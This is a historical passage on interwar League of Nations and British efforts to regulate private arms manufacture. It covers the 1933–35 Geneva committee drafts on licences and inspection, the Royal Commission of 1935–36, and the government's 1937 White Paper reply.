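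Each order would need a licence or declaration identifying the weapons, their number or weight, the factory and the customer, with details such as the calibre of guns and the tonnage of tanks. Governments would send a copy to the League at once. A Permanent Disarmament Commission, an international body the treaty was to create, would compare deliveries with quotas. It would also approve each supply of weapons for the countries whose armies the treaty was to limit, and gradually standardize those countries' weapons.

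The French proposal on ownership stopped short of abolishing private manufacture. After a transitional period, only works "belonging to the State or directly supervised by it" could make the listed weapons, so Schneider could have remained a private company if the French government supervised its factories. France still wanted the conference to consider abolition, but it had now written a plan for limiting armaments that did not depend on abolition. This is probably the best evidence in the League of Nations report that France, the leading advocate of abolition, did not regard it as indispensable.

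When the committee reported on 3 June, it had not studied the French plan. It also had not studied *Analogies between the Problem of the Traffic in Narcotic Drugs* (1933), a League of Nations memorandum of 4 May in which the Secretary-General compared arms control with drug control.

By this time the delegations disagreed even about which questions to settle first. Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan, Persia and the United States wanted the General Commission to decide how the treaty would limit war material, how much governments would publish, how international supervision would work and what to do about civil aviation. They thought the manufacturing rules would then be easy to draft. Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and Turkey wanted the Commission to first decide whether weapons could be limited at all without limits on their manufacture and trade.

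The committee had been waiting for some of these decisions for months. In November 1932 MacDonald had told the Commons that the committee needed rulings on the limitation of stocks and on the powers of the Permanent Disarmament Commission, according to Hansard (1932). Each group could reasonably say its own questions had to come first. A government will not agree to quotas for its factories before it knows how many weapons it may hold, but it may refuse to limit its weapons if its neighbour's factories are unrestricted. The Bureau had hoped to avoid this difficulty by putting both subjects in one treaty, but the delegates still had to negotiate them in some order.

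The General Commission took up the report on 6 and 7 June. Germany criticized the French amendments, and Britain and Italy reserved their positions, according to the Timaru Herald's *Limitation of Arms* (1933). The British minister Anthony Eden later explained in Hansard (1934) that the delegates left Henderson to negotiate with the governments with proposals for strict regulation, in the hope of adding a text to the treaty before its second reading. In July Henderson and the French premier and foreign minister discussed international control of arms, including privately made ones, according to Papers Past's *Mr Henderson in France*.

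In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*, sent after 16 June with President Roosevelt's approval, the US State Department reminded the delegation that the government no longer saw any constitutional objection to restricting private arms makers by treaty. The United States would agree to prohibit the manufacture of weapons that the treaty abolished. Firms could make weapons that the treaty limited in number, but only on a government's order and only to fill permitted stocks or for export.

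The licences would be national, with full publicity and prompt reports to the Permanent Disarmament Commission. Inspectors could examine government-owned weapons and private stocks in warehouses or in transit, but not the production process. The Americans had accepted the abolition supporters' point that a limit on weapons must also cover replacements, while leaving the factories privately owned. But inspectors who could see only finished weapons would have had trouble detecting a secret factory, the danger that those supporters had stressed.

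Germany withdrew from the conference and the League in October 1933, so the talks no longer included the country whose rearmament France most feared. In November the opposition in the House of Commons moved a vote of censure calling for, among other things, "the suppression of all private manufacture and trade in armaments", according to Hansard's *Disarmament*. The committee at Geneva resumed work only in mid-1934, when it took up an American compromise that relied on licences rather than abolition.

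## 1934–1935: the American plan for licences and inspection

The Disarmament Conference got past its dispute over abolishing private arms manufacture when the United States, which had opposed abolition, offered strict regulation instead. On 29 May 1934 the chief American delegate, Norman Davis, told the General Commission that his government would help work out "an effective system" for regulating the manufacture of and trade in arms. On 8 June the Commission told its committee on manufacture to resume work, and a week later the Americans circulated an outline of what they would accept. By 2 July the committee had adopted nine draft articles, which appear with the delegates' comments in the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1934).

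The committee's rapporteur, Komarnicki of Poland, said the committee had put off the question of abolishing private manufacture "for reasons of expediency". He thought it had settled the question by implication, for the time being, when it agreed on the strictest possible regulation. Gorgé of Switzerland said abolition had not left "the Utopian stage". Denmark, France, Poland and Spain had proposed abolition, but all four helped write rules that left the firms in private hands, and none made abolition a condition.

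The agreement had limited support. Twenty delegations sat on the committee, but Germany and Italy were not represented. Japan's delegate would only forward the results to Tokyo, and Britain's delegate said that his approval did not commit his government.

### Articles A to I

Under Article A, each government would take "entire responsibility" for the manufacture of and trade in arms on its territory. Article B would require it to pass laws for inspecting and supervising both. Governments would therefore have to answer to other countries for what private firms did, although several had admitted in 1932 and 1933 that they had no figures for their firms' output.

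Article C connected these duties to disarmament. Governments would forbid the manufacture of any weapon that the treaty banned or that exceeded its size limits, and would not make or import more weapons than their quotas allowed. As under the naval treaties, ministers could use these limits to decide which licence applications to refuse.

Articles D and E dealt with licences. Every arms maker needed a government licence, valid for a fixed number of years, that named the firm and the kinds of weapon it could produce. Every licence had to require the firm to report all its orders to the government immediately. Imports and exports needed separate licences. The committee chose national licences with compulsory clauses as a compromise between national and international licensing.

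Under Article F, governments would pass the information on to the proposed Permanent Disarmament Commission. They would send it:

- a list of state factories and what each one made;
- copies of all manufacturing licences;
- lists of orders, for state and private factories alike;
- copies of import and export licences, before the weapons crossed the frontier;
- yearly statements of production and trade.

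The Commission would publish all of this. The committee left the deadlines blank.

Article G required governments to carry out any large replacement programme, such as re-equipping their artillery, in stages and to announce at least the yearly instalments in advance. Countries that the treaty allowed to increase their armaments, in practice chiefly Germany, would have to do so at an agreed rate.

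Articles H and I provided for "permanent and automatic" inspection, meaning that inspectors would visit routinely, without anyone first having to accuse a government of cheating. They could not examine manufacturing processes, trade secrets or a company's finances. The French delegate, Aubert, accepted these exemptions but insisted that inspectors must sometimes see "stores accounts", the records of materials, half-finished parts and finished weapons entering and leaving a firm's warehouses. Inspectors could use these records to detect, for example, a firm that reported 100 guns after its stores had issued barrels for 200.

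### The same rules for companies and arsenals

The articles applied equally to state and private factories, except for procedures, such as applying for a licence, that made sense only for a private firm. Aubert thought unequal treatment was the real reason the 1925 trade convention and the 1929 manufacture draft had failed. Gorgé confirmed this for the trade convention, saying that many signatories, including Switzerland, would not ratify it until there was also a convention on manufacture.

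Equal treatment of state and private manufacture met the complaint Greece had made in 1925, because state arsenals would now have to report their output too. Persia's delegate, speaking for an importing country, was glad that the question was settled.

Equal treatment also changed the purpose of the rules. None of the nine articles dealt with the bribery, false reports or price-fixing on the League's list of 1921. The American delegate at the July meeting, Hugh Wilson, said instead that countries would feel safer if they knew what their neighbours were making and could be sure that preparations for a surprise attack would be discovered. This reasoning applied to all arms factories, whoever owned them. In the next round of talks, Denmark, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland came closest to addressing the old charges when they proposed licensing the agents who sold arms on commission.

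### A treaty without limits

On 20 November 1934 the American delegation submitted a full text, which appears in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume III* (1936). It set deadlines for the reports and described the inspections in detail, but it left out Articles C and G. Governments would have to report how many weapons they made, but the text did not limit the number.

The Americans had written the text so that it could become a treaty by itself, presumably because the general disarmament treaty was making no progress. In March 1934 Germany, which had left the conference, said it would accept supervision that applied equally to every country, but it also wanted an army of 300,000 men, three times what the Treaty of Versailles allowed. France told Britain it could not agree to legalize rearmament that Germany had already carried out in violation of the treaties.

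Leaving out the limits made the inspectors' purpose less clear. They could no longer check whether a country had more guns than it was allowed, only whether its government was reporting truthfully. When Wilson sent Washington the chapter on inspection that autumn, he wrote in *The American Delegate (Wilson) to the Secretary of State* that the narrower treaty "alters materially the nature and ends of supervision".

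The draft still allowed the Permanent Disarmament Commission to send a committee to each country at least once a year to inspect how the government controlled its arms industry and check whether its reports were accurate. Every country in a region would have an equal place on that region's committee, alongside members from elsewhere. The country under inspection would temporarily withdraw its member and send officials to accompany the committee, which could establish facts but not give orders. If one government accused another of breaking the treaty, a special investigation would require the votes of two-thirds of the whole Commission.

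The November text would have allowed these inspectors only to question people under oath and read official documents, not to examine guns. In late February 1935 Washington approved Wilson's proposal to add on-the-spot inspection, according to the US State Department.

The committee met again in Geneva from 14 February to 13 April 1935 and unanimously took the American draft as its starting point. Its report sets out the results in three columns, with the majority's text, still largely American, in the middle and rival proposals on either side.

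### An order for 100 field guns

Suppose that a private firm receives an order on 1 March for 100 field guns from a government that imports its artillery. The firm finishes the guns in November and ships them in December. The table compares what the Permanent Disarmament Commission would learn about this order under the majority's text of April 1935 and under the simpler system that Britain proposed.

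| Step | Majority text | British proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Firm receives its licence | A copy, in the next quarterly return | The same |
| Buyer's financial year begins | Planned spending, and the number of guns if the treaty listed them for advance notice | Planned spending only |
| 1 March: order placed | By 16 March, the number and calibre of the guns, the maker and the buying government | Nothing |
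| November: guns finished | Nothing automatic, but inspectors could count the guns in store | Nothing yet |
| December: guns shipped | Copies of the export and import permits, 15 days beforehand | Nothing yet |
| Following year | By 31 January, returns of the year's production and trade | By 1 March, the total value of guns made and exported in the last quarter, with their destination |

Under the majority's text, the buyer's neighbours could have learned of the order about nine months before the guns arrived, if the Commission published it promptly. They would have learned of the guns a year after the order under the British proposal, as part of a total that also covered howitzers, mortars and spare barrels.

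An export order is the easiest kind to check, because two governments have to report it and their papers must agree. If a government buys from a factory at home, only that government reports the order. If it ordered 150 guns and reported 100, inspectors could question the firm's employees, read its records of the order and count the guns in its store. But the majority's text barred them from the workshops and from inspecting weapons the army had already received, so they could see the extra 50 guns only between the end of production and delivery. Aubert called that moment "fleeting" and pointed out that inspectors would not know how fast the factory was working.

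The government would also have to hide the spending. The conference's experts on defence spending thought that comparing a country's manufacturing costs with its military budget would give "counterchecks of great value" for land weapons. They expected more trouble with aircraft, because the treaty's categories mixed military and civil planes.

A secret factory without a licence would be even harder to find. No return would list it, so inspectors would have to learn of it from a witness, or another government would have to suspect it and persuade two-thirds of the Commission members present to vote for an investigation. A country could also prepare for war without breaking the rules. It could truthfully report 100 guns while installing machinery for 1,000, because the draft exempted a firm's plans for expansion from inspection. And since the treaty contained no limits, an order for 10,000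 guns would have been as lawful as one for 100.

### Orders and inspections

At the opening meeting on 14 February, Lord Stanhope, a Foreign Office minister, announced that the British government rejected advance notice of orders and inspection on the spot. Wilson telegraphed that the statement came "as a severe shock" and was a direct blow to the French idea of any convention. Three days later Wilson reported that the Cabinet had known how the French would react when it made its decision, and that Stanhope saw little chance of a change.

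According to Hansard (1935), the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, told the Commons on 4 March that simpler methods were preferable because the American draft had "nothing to do with arms limitation". Britain would still accept local inspection as part of a treaty that limited arms. Hansard (1935) records that in April Lord Cecil, who had helped draft the Covenant, asked why Britain was taking a position that several other governments considered fatal to the talks.

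Stevenson, the British delegate, gave the fullest explanation at the committee's last meeting. Britain had asked itself "what there would be to supervise" under a treaty without limits, and found only documents. He said that orders were a poor guide because firms might never carry them out, whereas quarterly production figures would show the real trend. If the Commission doubted a government's figures, it could demand an explanation. If the explanation did not satisfy the Commission, it would publish that fact, and countries that felt threatened could decide what to do. Stevenson argued that "half a loaf is better than no bread", and preferred a modest treaty that everyone would sign to an ambitious one that several governments could not accept.

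He was right that inspection achieves less when a treaty sets no limits, but inspectors would still have had something to check, since a government that wanted to hide its rearmament would falsify those documents. The British procedure could show that a government had explained itself badly, but it could not establish how many guns that government had. Officials in Washington thought the British objections rested on false assumptions and asked Wilson whether the British delegation understood how limited the proposed inspections were.

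Admiral Ruspoli of Italy argued instead that publishing orders would encourage espionage and unfair competition, and would leave importing countries worse off in a crisis. He expected them to respond by building up stocks or opening their own factories, as opponents of abolition had also predicted in 1933. The example of the field guns suggests why. A hostile neighbour would know that 100 guns were on the way and would have months to press the supplier to cancel, or to attack before they arrived. An importer might well therefore prefer the British system, even though it revealed less about the neighbour.

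Japan opposed inspection, advance notice and the publication of orders, and was the only one of the three to reject the principle of treating state and private factories equally. The Japanese state owned most of the country's arms factories, so equal treatment would have exposed more of its production than a treaty confined to companies. Japan and Italy both refused to require government authorizations for state factories. In February, according to the US State Department, a Japanese diplomat suggested a regional agreement with the United States instead.

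Publishing arms orders also worried some governments that wanted a stronger treaty. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Sweden and Switzerland would report orders only if the treaty protected their firms from unfair competition. Czechoslovakia also wanted the Commission to keep the lists of orders secret, which would have protected the firms but left the public uninformed.

Poland sided with Britain on inspection, although it had once called for nationalization and sympathized with many of the French ideas. Its delegate said that a limited convention was better than none, and that he could not ignore the objections of the great producing countries.

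### What France and the Soviet Union wanted

France thought the American plan would warn other governments too late. Aubert argued that weapons had become the central issue in disarmament, because a country could train a soldier faster than it could build modern equipment in quantity. He therefore wanted each government to announce at the start of the financial year how many of certain important weapons it would make or buy and what it would spend on them. It would give notice again before production began. Navies already published their building programmes this way, and he wanted to extend the practice to some land and air weapons.

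The French also wanted inspectors to see important weapons at certain stages of manufacture, and agents of the Commission to live permanently in each country. This would have closed the largest gap in the example, since an inspector in the workshop could compare the guns under construction with the order. But it went well beyond what the Americans intended, and Wilson thought one French suggestion about control contradicted the basic principle of his draft. France had told Britain in 1934 that inspection was worth little unless governments also agreed on how to respond to the violations it exposed, but the draft provided only for reports and recommendations.

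The Soviet delegate, General Ventzoff, wanted the treaty to cover poison gas, most explosives, raw materials and factories that could switch to arms production in wartime. The American draft did not cover this wartime expansion. On poison gas, the majority replied that experts had already tried and failed to list the relevant substances. Ventzoff also criticized the British plan to publish the value of arms produced, because prices and currencies were too unstable for such figures to show how many weapons a country had made.

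His main objection was that publicity could not make any country feel safer until governments had agreed on the level of their armaments, and he wanted licences to be subject to whatever limits they accepted. By 1935, both the Soviet Union and Britain wanted disarmament before control of the factories. The Soviet Union saw no value in publicity alone, while Britain would not accept inspection without limits on armaments.

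### Why there was no treaty

The committee finished its first reading on 13 April and left governments to settle their differences before a second. Komarnicki admitted that the passages everyone had accepted were "not very numerous", especially on manufacture. Fourteen states had backed the American draft by late March. They could have signed it without Britain, Italy and Japan, but their firms would have had to disclose orders while competitors in those three countries kept theirs secret.

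The plan also had a weakness that none of the main groups had solved. A government that felt threatened was unlikely to go on publishing its orders without some promise of help, which the draft did not offer. The committee's lawyers had drafted articles that would suspend the rules on supplies for countries at war, and let any government suspend some of its obligations if it thought its security was in danger. The United States rejected the second of these, and France warned that one suspension would lead to another and could leave the whole convention without effect.

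The plan's failure is hard to blame on Germany, because the British Cabinet had decided against orders and inspection on 11 February 1935, before Germany openly repudiated the military limits of the Treaty of Versailles in March. The Italian and Japanese objections would also have applied to any similar plan. The German crisis did overlap with the committee's work, as shown by the dates of the telegrams listed in the State Department's *German rearmament, with unilateral repudiation of provisions of the Treaty of Versailles*. On 22 March Washington told Hugh Wilson that he could accept an adjournment but should not propose one.

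Germany's departure from the conference in 1933 probably mattered more than the events of March. Without Germany there was little hope of limits on arms, and Britain would not accept inspection without them. The Americans had separated their plan from the general treaty to save it from that deadlock, but the separation gave Britain its best argument against the plan. Aubert said that circumstances divided the two sides more than principle did. This may have been true of Britain. In June Stanhope suggested to Hugh Wilson that Britain might accept full publicity for numbers of weapons, and on-site inspection, in step with arms limitation. Washington replied that it would not compromise on the essential points unless this was likely to bring general acceptance soon, so Britain's suggestion was never tested.

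Relations among the delegates had little effect on the outcome. Aubert warmly thanked his opponents for improving the discussion, and Stevenson praised his colleagues' patience. This fits the historian Andrew Webster's account of a community at Geneva that could not overcome national interests.

Arthur Henderson, the president of the conference, attended the April meeting and said he was determined not to let the conference die. He hoped to convene its steering group in September, but the meeting was postponed, and on 3 September the US government told its delegation to give up its offices in Geneva. Henderson died on 20 October, and the second reading never took place. In September 1937 the League's Assembly recommended only that each member consider supervising arms manufacture and trade through its own laws, using the committee's work as a basis, as the League of Nations recorded the following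 year.

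## 1935–1937: the British Royal Commission on private arms manufacture

In 1935 and 1936, Britain held hearings on whether the charges against private arms firms were true, something the League never did in fifteen years of debate. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald announced a Royal Commission on private arms manufacture on 18 February 1935, a week after the Cabinet decided to oppose on-the-spot inspection in the Geneva talks. A Royal Commission is a temporary panel of outsiders who take evidence and advise the government.

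### Why ministers agreed to an inquiry

In February 1934, Labour asked the Commons to prohibit private arms manufacture. In November its deputy leader, Clement Attlee, moved that Britain should set an example by banning it at once, whatever other countries did. He now had material from the Nye Committee, a US Senate inquiry into the arms industry that had opened hearings in September and could seize companies' letters. Some of the letters came from Sir Charles Craven, the managing director of Vickers, who had advised an American submarine builder on a sale to Chile that "at the last minute something is always needed to grease the ways", according to Hansard's *Private Manufacture of and Trade in Arms*.

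Attlee thought arms firms obstructed disarmament, though he did not claim they were the main cause of war. He compared them to slum landlords, who had not created the slums by themselves but worked against every effort to clear them. The claim that the firms obstructed disarmament is more modest than the claim that disarmament was impossible while they existed, and it is easier to defend.

He also pointed out that Britain had not waited for other countries before abolishing the slave trade. Sir John Simon, the Foreign Secretary, replied that Parliament had abolished that trade altogether, not turned it into a state monopoly. Attlee's motion, by contrast, would have let Britain keep making as many weapons as the government thought necessary. Simon then read out the objections to abolition that the League's sub-committee had listed in 1921 alongside its well-known charges. They included the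 needs of importing countries and the rules on neutrality, which opponents of abolition had raised again at Geneva in 1933.

The Liberals proposed an inquiry. Attlee did not want one because he thought the facts were already known, and Simon had spoken so scornfully of the American inquiry, the Nye Committee, that he later had to retract his remarks in the Commons (TIME, *Parliament's Week*, 1934). But British newspapers were covering the Nye Committee extensively, and a Royal Commission would let ministers respond without conceding anything. The historian David Anderson, in *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry*, describes the Commission as an attempt to deflect public criticism. Edgerton (2008), in *The British military-industrial complex in history*, calls the campaign against the private arms industry the peace movement's greatest interwar campaign and credits it with winning the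 Commission.

### Ten million votes

Meanwhile, 38 organizations led by the League of Nations Union, a British society that supported the League, ran a national vote known as the Peace Ballot from November 1934 to June 1935. Half a million volunteers helped run it, and anyone over 18 could sign a form.

The fourth of the five questions asked whether "the manufacture and sale of armaments for private profit" should "be prohibited by international agreement". In the final count, which Papers Past preserves, 10,417,329 people answered yes, or 93.1 percent of those who gave a definite answer, and 775,415 answered no. Arming All Sides' *A Vote for Peace* (2014) gives 90.1 percent, which is the share of all 11,559,165 forms, including those with the question left blank.

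*The Peace Ballot* (Livingstone, Johnston and colleagues, 1935), the organizers' own account, records large majorities even in towns that made arms. In Birmingham, which had a major small-arms industry, 90.2 percent of definite answers were yes. The organizers thought the Royal Commission now had "emphatic evidence of the will of the people".

The vote was evidence of very wide support. About 38 percent of the adult population signed, though campaigners had collected the forms and people who disliked the exercise could ignore it. The vote is a poorer guide to what people wanted in place of private firms. The question did not mention a state monopoly, and the words "by international agreement" left out action by Britain alone, which was Attlee's policy. A separate question on all-round reduction of armaments got almost the same number of yes votes, but voters were not asked whether one depended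 on the other.

The Ballot's final result came too late to explain the Commission's appointment, but ministers could already see which way the vote was going. By 21 February 1935, the organizers had counted about two million votes, and 93.7 percent of the definite answers on private manufacture were yes.

### Seven commissioners without an oath

Sir John Eldon Bankes, a retired appeal judge, chaired the commission. Hansard (1935) lists MacDonald's other choices as Sir Thomas Allen of the co-operative movement, former League Secretariat official Dame Rachel Crowdy, the writer Sir Philip Gibbs, the law professor H. C. Gutteridge, the Lancashire businessman Sir Kenneth Lee and the journalist J. A. Spender. MacDonald said he had found it hard to choose members because he could not pick anyone who had publicly taken a side. George Lansbury, the Labour leader, complained that the trade unions had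 no representative.

The government gave the Commission three tasks:

1. to report whether it was practicable and desirable for Britain, alone or together with other countries, to prohibit private manufacture of and trade in arms and set up a state monopoly;
2. to report whether any steps could remove or reduce the kinds of objections to which the Covenant referred;
3. to examine Britain's controls on arms exports and say whether they needed revision.

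The Commission had no power to take evidence on oath. MacDonald thought it a mistake to assume that witnesses would make trouble, and promised to help if the chairman asked. The commissioners could call for papers, but ministers would hold back any official document they thought should stay secret. Hansard's *Arms Inquiry* records that Lord Marley asked in the House of Lords whether the Commission could compel firms to hand over agreements such as the one between Vickers and the Electric Boat Company, an American submarine builder. The Nye Committee had seized such papers, and the British hearings drew heavily on its findings. TIME's *Munitions Among Gentlemen* contrasted the fierce questioning in Washington with the "decorum and courtesy" in London.

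### The case for a state monopoly

More than fifty organizations, representing over two million people, made submissions supporting a ban, according to Arming All Sides. The Commission heard the critics first. David Lloyd George, the wartime prime minister, said that rearmament doubled the value of holdings in an arms company and disarmament halved it. Harry Pollitt, the Communist leader, used League statistics to show that Britain was the world's largest arms exporter. He also named Bankes among the people who sat on the boards of arms firms.

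The Union of Democratic Control, the pressure group behind the pamphlet *The Secret International*, gave more specific evidence. Its counsel, Sir William Jowitt, concentrated on gaps in export licensing. Aircraft and the raw chemicals for explosives did not need individual licences, so a firm could ship a "commercial" aeroplane and the buyer could fit the guns abroad. Jowitt thought only a complete ban on arms exports would stop this. That seems too strong, since the government could have required a licence for each aircraft, as it later did for military types.

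Another of the Union's witnesses, McKinnon Wood, had worked in military aviation research from 1914 to 1934. He said that the Air Ministry could not standardize aircraft designs because they began as the trade secrets of competing firms, and he was convinced that firms sold designs to foreign governments. He was arguing for state ownership on grounds of secrecy, but a state design office that kept its drawings from a possible enemy would also keep them from the inspectors whom supporters of disarmament wanted to send in. The campaign for abolition included people who wanted the state to get better weapons as well as those who wanted fewer weapons.

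Christopher Addison did the firms the most damage, because he attacked them on national defence. He had followed Lloyd George as Minister of Munitions in 1916, and he testified that private firms could not produce enough arms for the war until the government created the ministry in 1915 and took control of production. Attlee had made a related point about cost in the Commons. A wartime inquiry had found excessive profits and inefficient management in the large firms, and the price cuts that followed saved £400,000 a week on shells. Addison wanted a Ministry of Supply to be the country's only arms manufacturer.

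### The firms and Maurice Hankey

The chairman of Vickers, Sir Herbert Lawrence, appeared with Craven and the head of the foreign contracts department. They said the company made most of its profit in peacetime, which, if true, weakens the charge that it wanted wars. They also said the government, its main customer, already controlled it closely. These were reasonable points, but the witnesses presented them badly. Craven remarked that no gun had ever injured him, but he had once nearly lost an eye to a Christmas cracker. Lawrence thought people had sometimes exaggerated the sanctity of human life.

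Sir Harry McGowan of Imperial Chemical Industries agreed that his company had supplied both China and Japan while they were fighting each other. "I have no objection to selling to both sides," he told Gibbs. John Ball, whose Soley Armament Company sold off the British army's surplus small arms, said that he did not cause wars but intelligently anticipated them. Spender later wrote that hearing the evidence for the defence made him take the scandals much more seriously.

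In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, and the British government published a rearmament plan. The Commission adjourned. An MP asked whether ministers had sought the Commission's views on two paragraphs of the plan, and the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, said they had not (Hansard (1936)). The government was already organizing rearmament around private manufacturers while the Commission was still considering whether they should make arms.

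The hearings resumed in May with Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary to both the Cabinet and the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning. Hankey said he was speaking personally, but Baldwin told the Commons that Hankey's evidence broadly represented the views of officials in six departments (Hansard (1936)). A few days later, Baldwin said Hankey himself had suggested giving it (Hansard (1936)). Labour MPs objected that officials with the opposite opinion would not get the same chance.

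According to Papers Past's *Arms Commission*, Hankey said that private manufacture was "not so sinister, powerful, or inefficient as some witnesses affirmed", and that the idea of abolishing it terrified him. He defended price rings as the kind of rationalization found in other industries. He also defended arming possible enemies, arguing that Britain would then understand the weapons its soldiers faced. He cited the Dardanelles, where Turkish troops had used British munitions against the British in 1915, an example that probably weakened his case.

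### The war expansion argument

The argument that decided the matter concerned war expansion. Simon had set out most of it in the 1934 debate, and the Commission adopted and extended it:

1. A country at war needs many times more weapons than it does in peacetime, and nobody knows when the need will come.
2. A state monopoly works best when demand is steady. The Post Office can hire extra men for Christmas because it knows the date. Simon asked the House to imagine a Christmas with no fixed date, which everyone hoped would never arrive.
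3. To be ready for war, a state monopoly would have to maintain factories far larger than it normally needed. Idle plant is expensive, and it goes out of date unless someone keeps replacing it.
4. A private firm can keep its machines and skilled workers busy on civilian work between government orders, so the country has a reserve without paying for all of it.
5. In a major war even the arms firms and state factories together would not be enough, and most of the country's industry would have to switch to war work. It could do so quickly only if many firms already had some practice in making arms, and a peacetime monopoly would deprive them of that practice.

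Addison directly answered the fourth step with evidence that Britain had relied on private firms as its reserve in 1914 and that the reserve had failed. Simon replied that the Ministry of Munitions had succeeded by drawing private enterprise into arms production. He asked whether Addison could have done as well if Parliament had closed every private arms firm long before the war.

Both men had a point, and their arguments are compatible. The experience of 1915 suggests that private firms expand too slowly unless the state organizes them, but not that the state could have managed without them. Attlee also expected most wartime output to come from ordinary engineering firms with machinery ready to turn over to arms. The remaining dispute was whether those firms needed to make weapons in peacetime. The Commission offered a judgment on this without giving an example of a monopoly that had tried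 and failed to expand.

British planners did not consider the specialist firms as indispensable as this argument implies. Packard (2009), in *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, finds that wartime mass production by ordinary companies had made specialists like Vickers seem less important to planners. The state had been counting on these firms as a reserve, but Packard finds that no government between the wars had a policy for helping them adjust to peace.

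Ministers later wrote that expansion required the government to equip a large number of private firms with plant, tools and gauges. For aircraft they were using "shadow factories", which the state owned and experienced companies managed. A government could therefore draw on a company's skill without leaving the plant in private hands. The war expansion argument supports using private engineers and managers more strongly than it supports shareholder ownership of the works.

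The argument also had nothing to do with reducing armaments. At Geneva in 1933, supporters of abolition had counted slower wartime expansion of arms production as one of its benefits, but for a country starting to rearm against Germany, it was a reason to reject abolition.

### A unanimous report

The Commission's report, published as Command Paper 5292, came out on Monday, 2 November 1936, according to The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936), in the issue of 6 November. Other sources give earlier dates. A British letter to the League dated the report to February 1936, which must be wrong, since Hankey testified in May and the commissioners were still drafting on 30 July, according to Hansard (1936). The National Archives' *Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms* gives October as the month of publication. The government had the report by 12 October,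 when *The Times* described its contents (Papers Past's *British Findings*), but Baldwin said on 29 October that the printers still had it (Hansard (1936)).

All seven members signed the same conclusions, which the League of Nations reprinted at length along with the government's reply. They first considered a state monopoly on arms manufacture in every country. They thought this would be practicable if all governments agreed to it and could enforce it, but efforts to achieve it since 1920 had made little progress. They also thought producing governments were unlikely to sell weapons to other countries at cost, so the profit would go to taxpayers and "the inducement would remain". The commissioners concluded that, as things stood in 1936, a universal monopoly was unlikely to reduce the supply of arms or improve the prospect of peace.

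If the commissioners were right, abolishing private manufacture was mostly irrelevant to disarmament. They based their conclusion on reasoning about incentives, but the record of state exporters such as Norway's Raufoss works supports it. The Spectator noted that they also reversed the abolitionists' order by putting disarmament first. They thought an international limit on weapons would be the best cure for the evils of the arms trade, because countries that needed fewer weapons would buy fewer abroad.

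The commissioners wrote that a state monopoly in Britain alone "may be practicable; but it is undesirable". They had considered the moral case, the effect of the arms trade on peace and war, the practical merits of state production and the needs of imperial defence, chiefly the need to expand arms production in wartime.

The commissioners found that the charges of misconduct against British firms were "few and the evidence scanty". They were not persuaded that the firms had fomented war scares, did not believe the firms tried to bribe British officials, and had seen no evidence that the firms controlled newspapers. They did not consider the charges about price rings established.

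These findings are narrower than they seem. Most of the damaging letters from Washington concerned bribery abroad, but the commissioners had not looked for evidence of that and said they had no means of judging foreign firms. They also missed an important price ring. Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, shows that British warship builders formed a cartel in the lean 1920s and effectively fixed the prices the navy paid. By 1932 its members had code names, and they agreed what to bid for the battleship *Warspite*'s machinery. Miller calls it one of the most sophisticated profiteering groups of its day, and the Admiralty did not close it down until 1941. The cartel was active while the Commission sat, but the commissioners had little chance of finding it because they could not seize papers.

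The commissioners still wanted much more control than Britain had. They asked the government to take "complete responsibility" for the arms industry, under a minister with executive power over supply, costs and foreign orders in both peace and war. They wanted state factories to be able to make some of every type of weapon. They also favoured an international agreement based on the American draft of 1934, which the British government had resisted in early 1935. They thought the chance of such an agreement should not be missed, even if it achieved less than a treaty limiting arms.

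### The White Paper of May 1937

On 11 November 1936 Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, cited the Royal Commission's report in the Commons against nationalization, then said the government had scarcely had time to consider its recommendations (Hansard (1936)). In December Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour MP and prominent campaigner for abolishing private arms manufacture, asked for an assurance that the government would not shelve the report. Simon replied only that the government would not finish examining it before Christmas (Hansard (1936)).

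According to Arming All Sides, which draws on Anderson's research, the Cabinet gave the report to Hankey, who did nothing with it for three months. He submitted a draft reply in February 1937, and the government published it almost word for word as a White Paper, Command Paper 5451, dated 4 May. Hankey had earlier volunteered to testify against the critics before the same commission.

| The Commission's recommendation | The government's reply |
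|---|---|
| No state monopoly, in Britain or by international agreement | Accepted |
| A minister with executive power over arms supply in peace and war | Refused |
| State factories able to make some of every type of weapon | No general commitment; each case on its merits |
| Peacetime profits limited to a reasonable level | Agreed in principle; existing checks judged sufficient |
| Officers and officials to need a minister's approval before joining an arms firm | Noted for further study |
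| Agreement on the basis of the American draft | Sympathy with its principles, but no early action |
| Plans for the conscription of industry in wartime | Agreed that provisional plans were necessary |
| Export licences only where a sale is positively desirable | Refused |
| A separate licence for every arms export | Accepted for military aircraft and for bayonets, swords and lances |
| No private export of surplus arms | Refused, though such sales would not be a regular practice |

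The published White Paper quotes, one after another, the recommendations that contradicted government policy and openly rejects most of them. That does not fit the account in Arming All Sides, which calls the episode a cover-up and says Hankey's draft omitted those recommendations.

Ministers refused to create the new ministry mainly because a committee had advised against one in 1926 and because reorganization would delay rearmament. The concern about delay had some force in 1937, but partly because the government had waited. The navy, army and air force would keep buying their own weapons, with Inskip coordinating them. Ministers also argued that the Commission's remedies carried less weight because it had never ruled on whether the objections to private manufacture were valid. This was a fair criticism of the proposed rules against misconduct, but it didn't address the proposal for a supply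 minister, which rested largely on the need to plan for war.

The government was particularly firm in opposing state production of aircraft. It wrote that designs were changing so fast that state factories would settle on standard types too early, and that only competition between firms would keep designs improving. McKinnon Wood had seen the variety of designs as a defect. The government's argument was probably the better one for weapons whose technology was still changing quickly. It had not featured much in the League's debates, which were mostly about guns and ships.

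Ministers and the commissioners disagreed most sharply over exports. Officials had given evidence that foreign orders kept a nucleus of factories open for wartime, but the commissioners were not convinced. Ministers insisted that Britain was a small military power in peacetime that might have to become a large one, and that "productive capacity cannot be equated with idle plant". If the ministers were right, the war expansion argument required Britain to keep selling weapons abroad until a treaty limited armaments. The commissioners had accepted the argument at home but not this consequence.

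The government cited a parliamentary committee's March 1937 report that, as far as the committee could estimate, existing methods had prevented profiteering. The warship cartel was still operating at the time. The government also valued the Royal Dockyards as a check on private shipbuilders' prices, but the cartel had flourished alongside them.

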